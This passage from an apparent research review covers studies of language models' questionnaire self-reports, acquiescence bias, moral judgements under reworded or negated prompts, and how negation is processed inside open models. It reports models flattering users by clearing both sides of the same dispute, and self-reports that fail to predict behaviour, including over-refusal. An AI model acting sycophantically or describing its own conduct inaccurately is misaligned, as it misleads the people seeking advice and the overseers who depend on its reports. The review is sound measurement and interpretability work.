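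Sycophancy is also a poor explanation. A sycophantic model might agree with any statement it is shown, but this wouldn't explain why some models leaned towards disagreement. A model might also try to please by presenting itself as calm and agreeable, but it would then accept "I keep my cool" and reject "I worry about things", which the calculation counts as a trait rather than bias. Sycophancy could still contribute to the bias of models that lean towards agreement. Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training, so their results don't show whether the bias existed beforehand.

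Both directions of bias also appear with factual questions, where Hasan and colleagues found that some models prefer "yes" and others "no". But a model's bias may not be the same across tasks, since it was most stable within a single questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and gambles.

Some models follow the content when the wording is reversed. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models judged whether an action was wise and then answered three reversed versions, such as whether it was unwise or a mistake. Seven models took the same side under all three. Five of these, including three Gemma models, said "yes" to 19–36% of the questions with "wise" and to 75–90% of the reversed ones, so they were cautious about acting. Three Qwen3.5 models and Zhipu's GLM-4 32B switched sides under all three reversed wordings, which suggests that they had seemed cautious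 only because they preferred the word "no".

### What remains after removing the bias

Models may still differ in ways that personality questionnaires fail to measure. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or moral each word was. Because every model rated the same words, they could separate a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from differences in how it rated particular words. These word-specific differences accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seemed masculine or feminine. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from other models' ratings. So the differences between models aren't all bias. However, rating words is very different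 from describing oneself, and the study did not test whether the differences affect behaviour.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-training shapes models' self-descriptions in two ways. The first, persona installation, teaches models to present themselves as warm and absorbed in what they do, for example by agreeing that little things can make them happy. The second, attribution gating, stops them from claiming distress, loss of control or a desire for power, though they readily attribute these to a person.

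Models answered a 48-item questionnaire, with one scale for each process, both as themselves and as a typical person. Among the 41 models in the first round, the quarter with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, and at 0.47 when answering as a person. A general tendency to agree or disagree can't easily explain this difference, because the statements were the same.

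The second round covered 206 open models, 67 of which the researchers tested both before and after post-training. Warmth scores rose in 62 of the 67, and by 0.20 on average across all 67, while distress scores rose by only 0.04. If post-training had simply made models agree more with any statement, both scores should have risen by similar amounts, unless gating held the distress scores down. Part of the change may also come from a difference in procedure. The models without post-training could not follow the chat format, so the researchers forced them to answer with a number.

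Plisiecki and colleagues also measured acquiescence with two pairs of opposite statements. The correlation between warmth and distress scores fell from 0.36 to 0.03 when they controlled for acquiescence, so indiscriminate agreement had created nearly all of the apparent link. The control had less effect on the evidence for gating. Models with lower distress scores had a larger gap between their answers as a person and as themselves, and this correlation only weakened from −0.67 to −0.62. Still, four statements are a crude measure of acquiescence, and only four of the 24 items on each scale are reversed. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that a questionnaire with so few reversed items will look more consistent than it should.

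### When self-reports predict behaviour

A questionnaire might still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that earlier tests were unfair, because broad personality traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people. They instead asked 11 models about specific attitudes and intentions, such as how carefully the models meant to play a card game, and then gave them the task. The table shows how well these self-reports predicted changes in each model's behaviour across settings and prompts.

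| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the pooled correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was +0.40 for all the tasks except implicit bias, which is within the usual range for people. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions. For implicit bias, the correlation was negative, so models tended to give more stereotyped answers when they had expressed a stronger intention to avoid them.

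Asking the questions partly causes the correlation between self-report and behaviour within a conversation. A model that has just evaluated a policy can still see its answers during the task, and tends to adopt the policy. In separate conversations, the models described their intentions about sycophancy fairly consistently, but their behaviour changed and the correlation disappeared. When the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation. The honesty results best support the view that a specific self-report can be informative even when the model can't see it later.

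Questions written about chatbots' habits do not solve the problem either. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about tendencies such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers, and put each item to each model 30 times in fresh conversations. The scales were highly reliable by the usual measures. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The correlation between self-reports and ratings averaged 0.09 across five traits. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but even that figure is uncertain with only 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was far less guarded than the average model according to its self-reports, but slightly more guarded according to the raters.

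These results are compatible with those of Kocielnik and colleagues, who asked whether one model's behaviour changes along with its self-report. Contreras asked whether models that call themselves cautious are more cautious than other models. Anyone who chooses the safer of two models by questionnaire, for instance one about dangerous behaviour, is relying on the relationship Contreras tested, for which the evidence is weaker.

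## Moral judgements and disputes between two people

A chatbot's advice on whether to report a colleague or forgive a friend is of little use if it depends on how the user phrases the question. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers can't mark the advice right or wrong, but they can check whether it stays the same when they reword the question or when the other person in a dispute asks it. Models often fail both checks. Many lean towards "no" or "disagree" when the wording changes, and many side with whoever is telling the story.

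### "He should rob the store"

Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The prompt proposes either that he should rob the store or that he should not, and the model has to agree or disagree. Each model answered every dilemma 30 times in each of four wordings, which produced about 27,000 decisions.

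To compare the wordings, Elkins and Chun convert each answer into a verdict on the act. Agreeing that the repairman should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. Their Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of endorsement across the wordings:

NSI = max P(endorse) − min P(endorse)

A model that gives the same verdict in every wording scores 0, and one that reverses completely scores 1. With only two wordings, the index is the coherence sum in another form. If a model agrees with "should" at a rate of p₀ and with "should not" at a rate of p₁, its endorsement rates are p₀ and 1 − p₁, so

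NSI = |p₀ + p₁ − 1|

This is zero only when the two rates of agreement sum to one.

By this measure, the four small open models in the study endorsed the acts 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". They seemed to favour an act more when the statement forbade it because they mostly answered "disagree" to both wordings. The table converts the published endorsement rates back into raw answers.

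| Dilemmas | Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Accepted or rejected both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | Small open | 24% | 23% | rejected 53% |
| All 14 | US commercial | 25% | 66% | rejected 9% |
| All 14 | Chinese commercial | 37% | 79% | accepted 16% |
| Robbery | Small open | 52% | 0% | rejected 48% |
| Robbery | US commercial | 40% | 2% | rejected 58% |
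| Robbery | Chinese commercial | 25% | 59% | rejected 16% |
| Soldier | Small open | 100% | 0% | none |
| Soldier | US commercial | 50% | 12% | rejected 38% |
| Soldier | Chinese commercial | 48% | 75% | accepted 23% |

Elkins and Chun call the small models' pattern negation blindness, but the models' answers to individual dilemmas don't fit that description. A model that ignored "not" would agree equally often with a proposal and its negation. The small models did so on average, but not within each dilemma. They agreed about half the time that the repairman should rob the store, and never agreed that he should not. In another dilemma, a soldier is ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models always agreed that he should fire and never agreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun give this as a case in which the models ignored the negation,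 but the two answers are consistent with each other.

Simple sycophancy does not explain the results either, because a model that agreed with whatever it was shown would accept both proposals instead of rejecting both. Elkins and Chun also consider a subtler kind, in which the models side with a sympathetic protagonist such as the desperate father. That would explain why they rejected the proposal that he should not rob the store. But it should also have made them accept the proposal that he should, and the US models did so only 40% of the time.

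Averaging over dilemmas makes the commercial models seem more coherent than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel, just as they do when averaging over models. Across all the dilemmas, the US models' two rates of agreement sum to 91%, which looks nearly coherent, but these models rejected both proposals about the robbery at least 58% of the time. On the medical dilemmas, the commercial models together agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time, so they must have accepted both at least 34% of the time.

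### What the models meant by "disagree"

Recent US models' answers implied 98% of the time that the repairman was free to rob the store, but the format probably misled the models. The prompt did not ask a question about the proposal or explain what agreeing would mean, and the dilemma ended with "Should he rob the store?" A "disagree" answer to the proposal that he should not rob it may have expressed disagreement with the robbery, much as "no" is ambiguous after a negative question.

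Two human annotators read 198 of the replies, including the reasoning that the models gave after their decisions. Of the 102 replies that the agree-or-disagree measure counted as endorsements, they found that 39 (38%) did not endorse the act, and in 25 of those the model gave reasons against it. The decision and the reasoning contradicted each other in 32% of the coded replies from small open models, compared with 4.5% for US models and 3% for Chinese ones.

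The effect of negation is also smaller when people code the reasoning in the replies. With every model weighted equally, the original measure shows endorsement of about 28% for "should" and just over 41% for "should not". The human coding, weighted to represent all the replies, gives 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". These estimates rest on a small sample, but they suggest that the models' opinions about the acts changed much less than their use of the word "disagree". A program that records only the decision might therefore register a reversal even when the full reply expresses a fairly stable view.

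Elkins and Chun give two other reasons for caution. "Should" and "should not" are contraries, which can both be false, so rejecting both is not always incoherent. Two of the four wordings also change more than polarity. In the robbery dilemma, these wordings are that the repairman should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store, and that he should not save her if it means he must rob the store. Across the dilemmas, the small models always disagreed with proposals of the second form, which the measure counts as 100% endorsement of the act. But one can object to abandoning a daughter without approving of robbery, and of the 57 coded replies counted as endorsements under this wording, 26 did not endorse the act.

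The models' ranking includes these compound wordings, so it measures more than sensitivity to "not". Scores on the index range from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two of the small models. Small size isn't the only risk factor, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, scored 0.71, higher than one of the small open models. Random variation between answers doesn't explain the scores, because measured sensitivity rose when Elkins and Chun removed the randomness from the models' choice of words.

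Reasoning helped in the one comparison they report here. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. With reasoning, its rates of agreement on the simple pair, averaged over the dilemmas, added up to within 0.01 of one. A companion study, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covers 23 models and 39,975 decisions. Its prompt explicitly asked whether the model agreed with "this decision" and told it to think through the ethical considerations first. The mean index was still 0.52, and reasoning reduced it for some models but not others. The explicit question and the request to think were therefore not enough to make the answers stable, though "this decision" could refer to either the proposal or the act.

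### A preference for "no"

A choice between two courses of action makes a cleaner test, because the person has to take one of them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people and models on such choices. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. In one version, the question is whether you leave the call to help. In the other, it is whether you stay on the call rather than help. Models tended to answer "no" to both, although "no" means staying in the first version and leaving in the second. Neither question contains a "not", so negation blindness can't explain these answers.

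The models, like people, showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, but this can't explain their contradictory answers either. A model that simply favoured inaction would say "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, which is consistent. Separating omission bias from a preference for helping also requires a version in which helping takes no action, such as one where the meeting hasn't started and the roommate is sitting next to you. 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. Models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required none.

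Cheung and colleagues first noticed the lean towards "no" in their early dilemmas, then confirmed it with reworded versions and a new sample of 474 people. They found it again in a study of everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit, with 491 participants. People's decisions in that study shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, according to 404 Media. The shift for the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

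In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases came from. As Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the version trained as a chatbot showed both omission bias and the lean towards "no". Neither bias appeared in the version without post-training or in Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. Centaur is the more informative comparison because it shows that further training alone doesn't produce the biases. The result for the version without post-training is harder to interpret, since a model that answered at random would also show no preference for "no". All three versions also belong to one family, so other companies' models may have acquired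 the bias differently.

Later work suggests that an apparent preference for "no" mixes three things, because a model that answers "no" rejects the proposition, uses the word "no" and picks whichever option the prompt printed in that position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the three with 20 dilemmas, ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials. Bias from the form of the answer was widespread but differed between models, and the largest apparent biases were almost entirely superficial. Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices. A model that says "no" twice about the roommate may therefore have no settled reluctance to approve of things, and might answer consistently if it could choose between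 "leave" and "stay".

### The same quarrel from both sides

Disputes between two people allow a different test, in which the experimenter keeps the question the same but changes who asks it. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and ask whether they were at fault, and other users vote on the answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on such posts. When the forum had blamed the writer, the models judged the writer not at fault 42% of the time. But these judgements may reflect moral standards that differ from the forum's, rather than a tendency to please the writer.

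In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each model both sides of the dispute in a later version of the benchmark. They started with posts in which the forum had cleared the writer and GPT-4o judged that the other person was clearly in the wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. In one original post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. The model had to answer each post with only "YTA" ("you're the asshole") or "NTA" ("not the asshole"). Cheng and colleagues define moral sycophancy as answering "NTA" to both versions.

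Across 11 models and 1,591 pairs of posts, this happened 48% of the time on average. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. When the models could write a full reply, they accepted both tellers' framing of events in 76% of pairs.

This failure differs from those in the negation tests. The mother and daughter ask separate questions about their own conduct, and the model gives each the answer that suits her, even though it can understand both posts perfectly. A model could therefore pass every test of the word "not" and still back both sides, so training it on negated sentences would probably not help. Neither person is likely to notice the problem, because each receives a clear and relevant answer.

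The two verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because it is possible that neither the mother nor the daughter did anything wrong. The forum has a verdict for that situation, but the test didn't offer it. Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts with a clear wrongdoer, so "nobody" was unlikely to be the right answer, at least by the forum's standards.

The score also counts only one kind of error. A model that blamed every writer would score 0%, the same as a model that always identified the wrongdoer, so some low scores could reflect harshness instead of consistency. On posts where the forum had blamed the writer, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was less accepting of the writer's framing than people were.

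The habit may come partly from ratings of replies. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of replies to requests for advice in post-training data. The preferred replies validated the user's feelings 38% of the time, and the rejected ones 33%. The difference is small and concerns emotional support, not verdicts about who was at fault.

### One model, two rates

Nearly all such studies access models through an application programming interface (API), which developers use. Most people use a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions or route messages differently. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested whether this matters by giving 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both channels.

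All four models cleared both tellers at different rates through the API and in their consumer interfaces. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of the pairs through the API and 43.0% in its consumer interface. The other three models did so more often in the consumer interface, ChatGPT by 24.2 percentage points. The results give little reason to think the problem is fading in newer models. Through the API, DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers more often than the 65% that Cheng and colleagues had measured for DeepSeek-V3, although the two studies used different numbers of pairs.

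Chance variation can't account for gaps this large. Klem and Peters submitted every prompt three times in the consumer interfaces and got the same verdict all three times in 91.4% of cases. The gaps also remained when they removed most of the randomness from the API answers of the three models that allowed it. They could not tell which feature of the interfaces caused the gaps. They suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate in its consumer product might partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but culture alone doesn't explain much, because the same company's API produced the highest rate they quote.

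The models mostly answered without extended reasoning. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning by comparing two older DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 cleared both people of blame in 66% of pairs. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, did better but still cleared both in 49%.

### Did the two tellers give different facts?

Backing both sides may be reasonable when a model is given two different accounts. In one pair that Klem and Peters quote, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went to a sports bar for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". If each teller leaves out whatever looks bad, fair-minded people who each heard only one account might clear whoever told it. The Reddit votes don't show whether people would do this, because users voted only on the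 original posts.

The defence is partly right, because missing details did inflate the measured rate of moral sycophancy. Wang checked the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

The pairs may have another fault. In their printed instructions, Cheng and colleagues tell GPT-4o to change "Am I the asshole?" into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" If the mother asked that about her daughter, "not the asshole" would clear the daughter again, and the two verdicts would agree. But the rewritten posts that both studies quote ask about the writer's own conduct, so it is unclear whether any pairs have this problem.

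Differences in the facts each teller gives also can't explain why DeepSeek cleared both tellers almost twice as often through one channel as through the other, since it received the same pairs of stories through both. Details other than the facts can matter too. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions a study in which changing the pronouns, tone and other cues in stories from the same forum could reverse models' advice.

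### Loyalty or leniency

The models may be reluctant to blame anyone, so these results don't prove that they were following the speaker. Answering "no" to "Am I at fault?" always pleases the person asking. A model with the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found would therefore look sycophantic in this test even if it ignored who was speaking. Huang and colleagues found the same lean when they asked models whether Finn, a character in a story rather than the user, had done something wrong.

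Rewriting the posts in the third person should help to distinguish the two explanations, because the user is no longer a party to the conflict. Cheng and colleagues tried this as a remedy, but it barely changed how often the models cleared both parties. The share of such pairs went from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B and from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. If sycophancy towards the writer explained the verdicts, these rates should have fallen much further. General leniency fits the results better, as does a tendency to accept the point of view from which a story is told.

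In the full replies, however, rewriting the posts in the third person reduced how often GPT-4o accepted both parties' framing from 74% of pairs to 25%, and how often Llama 3.3 70B did so from 80% to 4%. Deference to the user would explain these drops. But on the separate set of posts where the forum had blamed the writer, the same rewriting made both models slightly more likely to accept the writer's framing, which is hard to reconcile with deference. Wang also changed the prompts and concluded that some of the sycophancy was genuine, particularly when the model was already uncertain.

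A more direct test would change the question so that the mother and daughter each ask, "Was I right to do that?" A sycophantic model would say "yes" to both, and a model biased toward answering "no" would blame both. A lenient model would also say "yes" to both, so the experimenter would still need a version in which someone outside the family asks about each of them.

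## How the word "not" is processed inside a model

When a model gives the same answer to a statement and its negation, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether it missed "not" or processed it and still answered wrongly. With an open model, they can also inspect the activations and change them to see whether the answer changes. In the small open models they have studied, "not" nearly always shifts the scores of the possible answers in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

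### Suppression and construction

A model could complete the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by suppression or by construction. In suppression, "animal" raises the scores of many animals and "not an amphibian" lowers the scores of frogs and newts, but the model never represents the idea of "not an amphibian". In construction, the model combines "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of that idea, which raises the scores of dogs and other suitable animals.

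"Not" is harder to handle than most words. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", both "Colosseum" and "country" make "Italy" more likely, so a model can add up their effects. The effect of "not" depends on the word it applies to. It doesn't make any particular answer more likely by itself, so the model has to combine the two words somehow.

### Sensitive but wrong

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou and colleagues turned 162 questions into 648 pairs of prompts by putting each question into four sentence templates. One prompt in each pair contains a negative word and the other contains "indeed". The correct completion is "frog" for "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "dog" for the version with "not". The researchers tested six open models without post-training, each with roughly 7 billion parameters.

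They compared the scores of the two candidate answers. Let D be the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog":

- The model is right on the affirmative prompt if D(affirmative) < 0.
- It is right on the negated prompt if D(negated) > 0.
- It is sensitive to the negation if D(negated) > D(affirmative).

Suppose "frog" scores 9 and "dog" scores 4 on the affirmative prompt, so D is −5. On the negated prompt, "frog" scores 7 and "dog" scores 6, so D is −1. The model is sensitive to "not", which has moved D four points towards "dog". But it is still wrong, because "frog" scores one point higher. "Frog" has gone from about 148 times as likely as "dog" to about 2.7 times as likely.

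The table shows that models were often sensitive but wrong. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

| Model | Right on affirmative prompts | Right on negated prompts | Sensitive | Right on negated prompts, late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
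| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Sensitivity is a lenient measure, because a shift of any size counts and a random shift would count half the time. Some of the shift could come from "indeed" making "frog" more likely rather than "not" making it less likely. But the results don't depend on the choice of "frog" and "dog". When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, the models were right on 53% to 64% of negated prompts and sensitive in at least 97% of pairs.

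### Disabling late attention

One of the mistakes they observed was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". They suspected that some attention heads take a shortcut by promoting words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird", whether or not the sentence contains a negation. To test this, they used a method called attention sinking:

1. They chose a layer and restricted every attention head from there to the last layer.
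2. A restricted head could collect information only from the current token and from a marker at the start of the text, which carries no useful information. It could no longer bring in anything from words such as "fly".
3. They left the rest of the model running and compared the scores of the two answers.
4. They repeated this with different starting layers and reported the one that gave the most correct answers to negated prompts.

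The restriction is fairly mild, because the last token of these prompts already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to the opening marker and itself. Attention heads tend to focus on the marker when no other token is relevant to their function.

Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points in all six models. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model, and accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal. The later attention layers were therefore causing some of the errors. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. The models also still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention can't be the only cause.

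In Llama 3.1, the layers where attention helps accuracy on negated prompts are close to those where it hurts. Disabling attention in a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same around layer 17 increased it.

Later layers can override a correct answer in other tasks too. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that when models were asked to count the characters in a word, their activations contained the correct count, but the last layers lowered its score.

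Merely mentioning a word can also make it more likely, as with the apple that Megan did not eat in the Dutch stories. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention a word. In most of them, the forbidden word was more likely just after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. Some attention heads raised its probability and others lowered it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B was told to avoid a concept, that concept was much easier to detect in its activations than one the prompt never mentioned. An instruction to avoid a word differs from a statement that something is false, but both put the word into the prompt.

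### Where the shortcuts come from

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model that scored near 50% on negated prompts was guessing, using versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its first phase of training. Accuracy on these prompts fell steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing would have kept it at about 50%, so the fall suggests that the model had learned to prefer the affirmative answer.

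The researchers infer that the shortcut heads formed early in training, but the evidence is indirect because they tracked the model's accuracy, not the heads themselves. None of the six models had been through post-training, so sycophancy learned at that stage can't explain these errors.

### Building "not a gas"

Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process a negated phrase correctly. By layer 4, the activations at a word such as "amphibian" showed almost perfectly whether "not" came before it, so attention had evidently copied that information from "not" to the word it negated. In the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, attention carried information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

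The researchers examined this information with the logit lens, which converts the output of a middle layer directly into scores for words. For "not a gas", the layers promoted "solid". For "not in Asia", they promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean", "inland". These examples support construction, because the model was promoting words that fit the negated phrase. There was also some suppression, such as when the layers lowered the scores of "Europeans" and "europe" for a phrase about not being in Europe.

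Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers. In more than 80% of examples, at least one of these words fitted the negated phrase. A similar check of the lowest-scoring words found evidence of suppression in just over 30%. Finding one suitable word among as many as 90 is easy, so the 80% figure overstates the evidence. The comparison still suggests that construction was more common than suppression, at least in forms this method can detect.

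Later layers turned the constructed idea into specific answers. After a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers found components they could interpret this way for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they examined by hand.

### A shared signal for "not"

The benchmark on which models repeated "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain came with a second study of models' internals. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon and colleagues examined four post-trained models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They started with questions on which the model had switched to another answer of the right kind.

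For each question, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, with and without the negation, and subtracted one set from the other. The resulting changes pointed in similar directions across questions. They should have had little in common if "not" simply replaced one answer with another, such as "Madrid" with "Paris" in one question and "blue" with "red" in another. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the changes' average similarity to the mean change reached 0.853. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal.

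Subtracting the signal from the activations restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3 12B. The evidence from the other models is mixed. At the layer used for the main comparison, subtracting the signal raised the share of original answers from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B. It made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B.

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence for such a signal in translation. They calculated the average difference between the activations for negative and affirmative sentences, then added or subtracted a multiple of it while six open models translated other sentences. With English sentences, adding it inserted a negation into 87% to 99% of the translations, depending on the model, and subtracting it removed the negation from 77% to 95%. Random changes of the same size typically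 inserted no negations and seldom removed any. The difference calculated from English sentences also worked for French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

Llama 3.1 8B responded strongly in this study, with rates of 95% and 91%. The method may explain why the results differ. Nguyen and colleagues changed the activations at every word of the sentence, by several times the average difference, while Yoon and colleagues changed them only at the last token of the prompt.

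The similarity of 0.853 that Yoon and colleagues found in Gemma 3 12B may be inflated. In the translation study, a single number in the same model's activations was so large that it raised the average similarity between the directions for different languages from 0.67 to 0.97, but it had almost no effect on the translations. The experiments in which researchers changed the activations are therefore better evidence.

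The models in the translation study preserved negation almost perfectly without intervention. Models of this size can therefore represent and use "not", even though they often fail to act on it when completing a sentence. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that match images with captions. "Not" changed a caption's representation in a consistent way but barely changed which images matched it.

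### Less "Madrid", more "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues found that the negation signal changes the later layers of Gemma 3 12B in three ways. First, the model retrieves the original answer less strongly. It retrieves "Madrid" from words such as "Spain", which normally receive 36% of one attention head's attention but only 9% when the model responds correctly to "not". Second, other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which raises the scores of cities in general. Third, some neurons, small units that process each token separately, raise the score of a particular city, such as Paris.

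To test whether these parts mattered, the researchers reset them to the values they had without "not". They then measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer, where 100% would be a complete return. Resetting five heads moved it back by 21%, resetting 256 neurons by 25%, and resetting both by 35%. Resetting random heads moved it back by about 2%, and random neurons by about 0.1%, so the selected parts do account for some of the effect of "not".

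The neurons tend to promote the same alternative whatever the original answer was. The model makes "Madrid" less likely and its usual alternative more likely, but doesn't seem to search for a city other than Madrid. This method fails when the usual alternative is itself the original answer, which would explain why models repeated their most common answers more often.

### Why confident answers are hard to overturn

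Models also repeated answers more often when they had been more confident of them. To see why this might happen, suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by six points without "not", and adding "not" moves the balance four points towards "Paris". "Madrid" still leads by two, but if it had started only three points ahead, "Paris" would now lead by one. Unless the effect of "not" grows with the model's confidence, it will most often fail to change the answers the model is most confident of.

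The changes inside Gemma 3 12B were weaker when it repeated its answer than when it changed it. The head that retrieves the original answer reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 38% to 17% when the model repeated its answer, and from 36% to 9% when the model changed it.

The researchers then strengthened the effect of "not" in cases where the model had failed. The model still repeated 95% of its answers when they blocked what five retrieval heads collected from words such as "Spain". Doubling the response of the 256 neurons reduced this to 59%, and doing both reduced it to 58%. A stronger correction can therefore fix some failures, but more than half remained.

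It is also unclear what makes the original answer strong. If the retrieval heads were responsible, they should have supported the original answer more strongly when the model failed. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in those cases.

### Training a larger correction

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the effect that "not" already has on the model's scores, and exaggerates it more when the model was more confident of its original answer. The target scores for the first token of the answer are

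target = original + β × (negated − original)

where "original" and "negated" are the scores the untrained model gives without and with the negation. The multiplier β starts at 1 and rises, up to a limit of 20, until some other answer leads the original one by as much as the original answer used to lead its closest rival.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 4 without "not", and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 6. A β of 3 triples these changes, giving target scores of 10 + 3 × (−2) = 4 for "Madrid" and 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 for "Paris", so "Paris" leads by six. If the scores without "not" had been 10 and 8, the original changes would have put "Paris" ahead by two, a large enough lead for β to stay at 1. The model learns to match the target on negated questions, while a second part of the objective penalises changes to its answers on ordinary ones.

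Gemma 3 12B was trained on 14,951 question pairs from one factual benchmark, and ALiT was compared with three standard methods. The table shows how often the model changed a correct answer when the question was negated. The next two columns cover the five benchmarks it was not trained on. A variety score of 39% means the most common answer of each type made up 61% of the answers on average.

| Training | Changed answers, training benchmark | Changed answers, other benchmarks | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers | General ability |
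|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 47% | 97% | 80% | 78.04 |
| ALiT | 97% | 85% | 98% | 76% | 77.68 |
| Imitating an alternative answer | 97% | 87% | 99% | 39% | 76.98 |
| Preferring an alternative to the original | 100% | 99% | 53% | 84% | 77.36 |
| Penalising the original answer | 100% | 89% | 58% | 84% | 77.95 |

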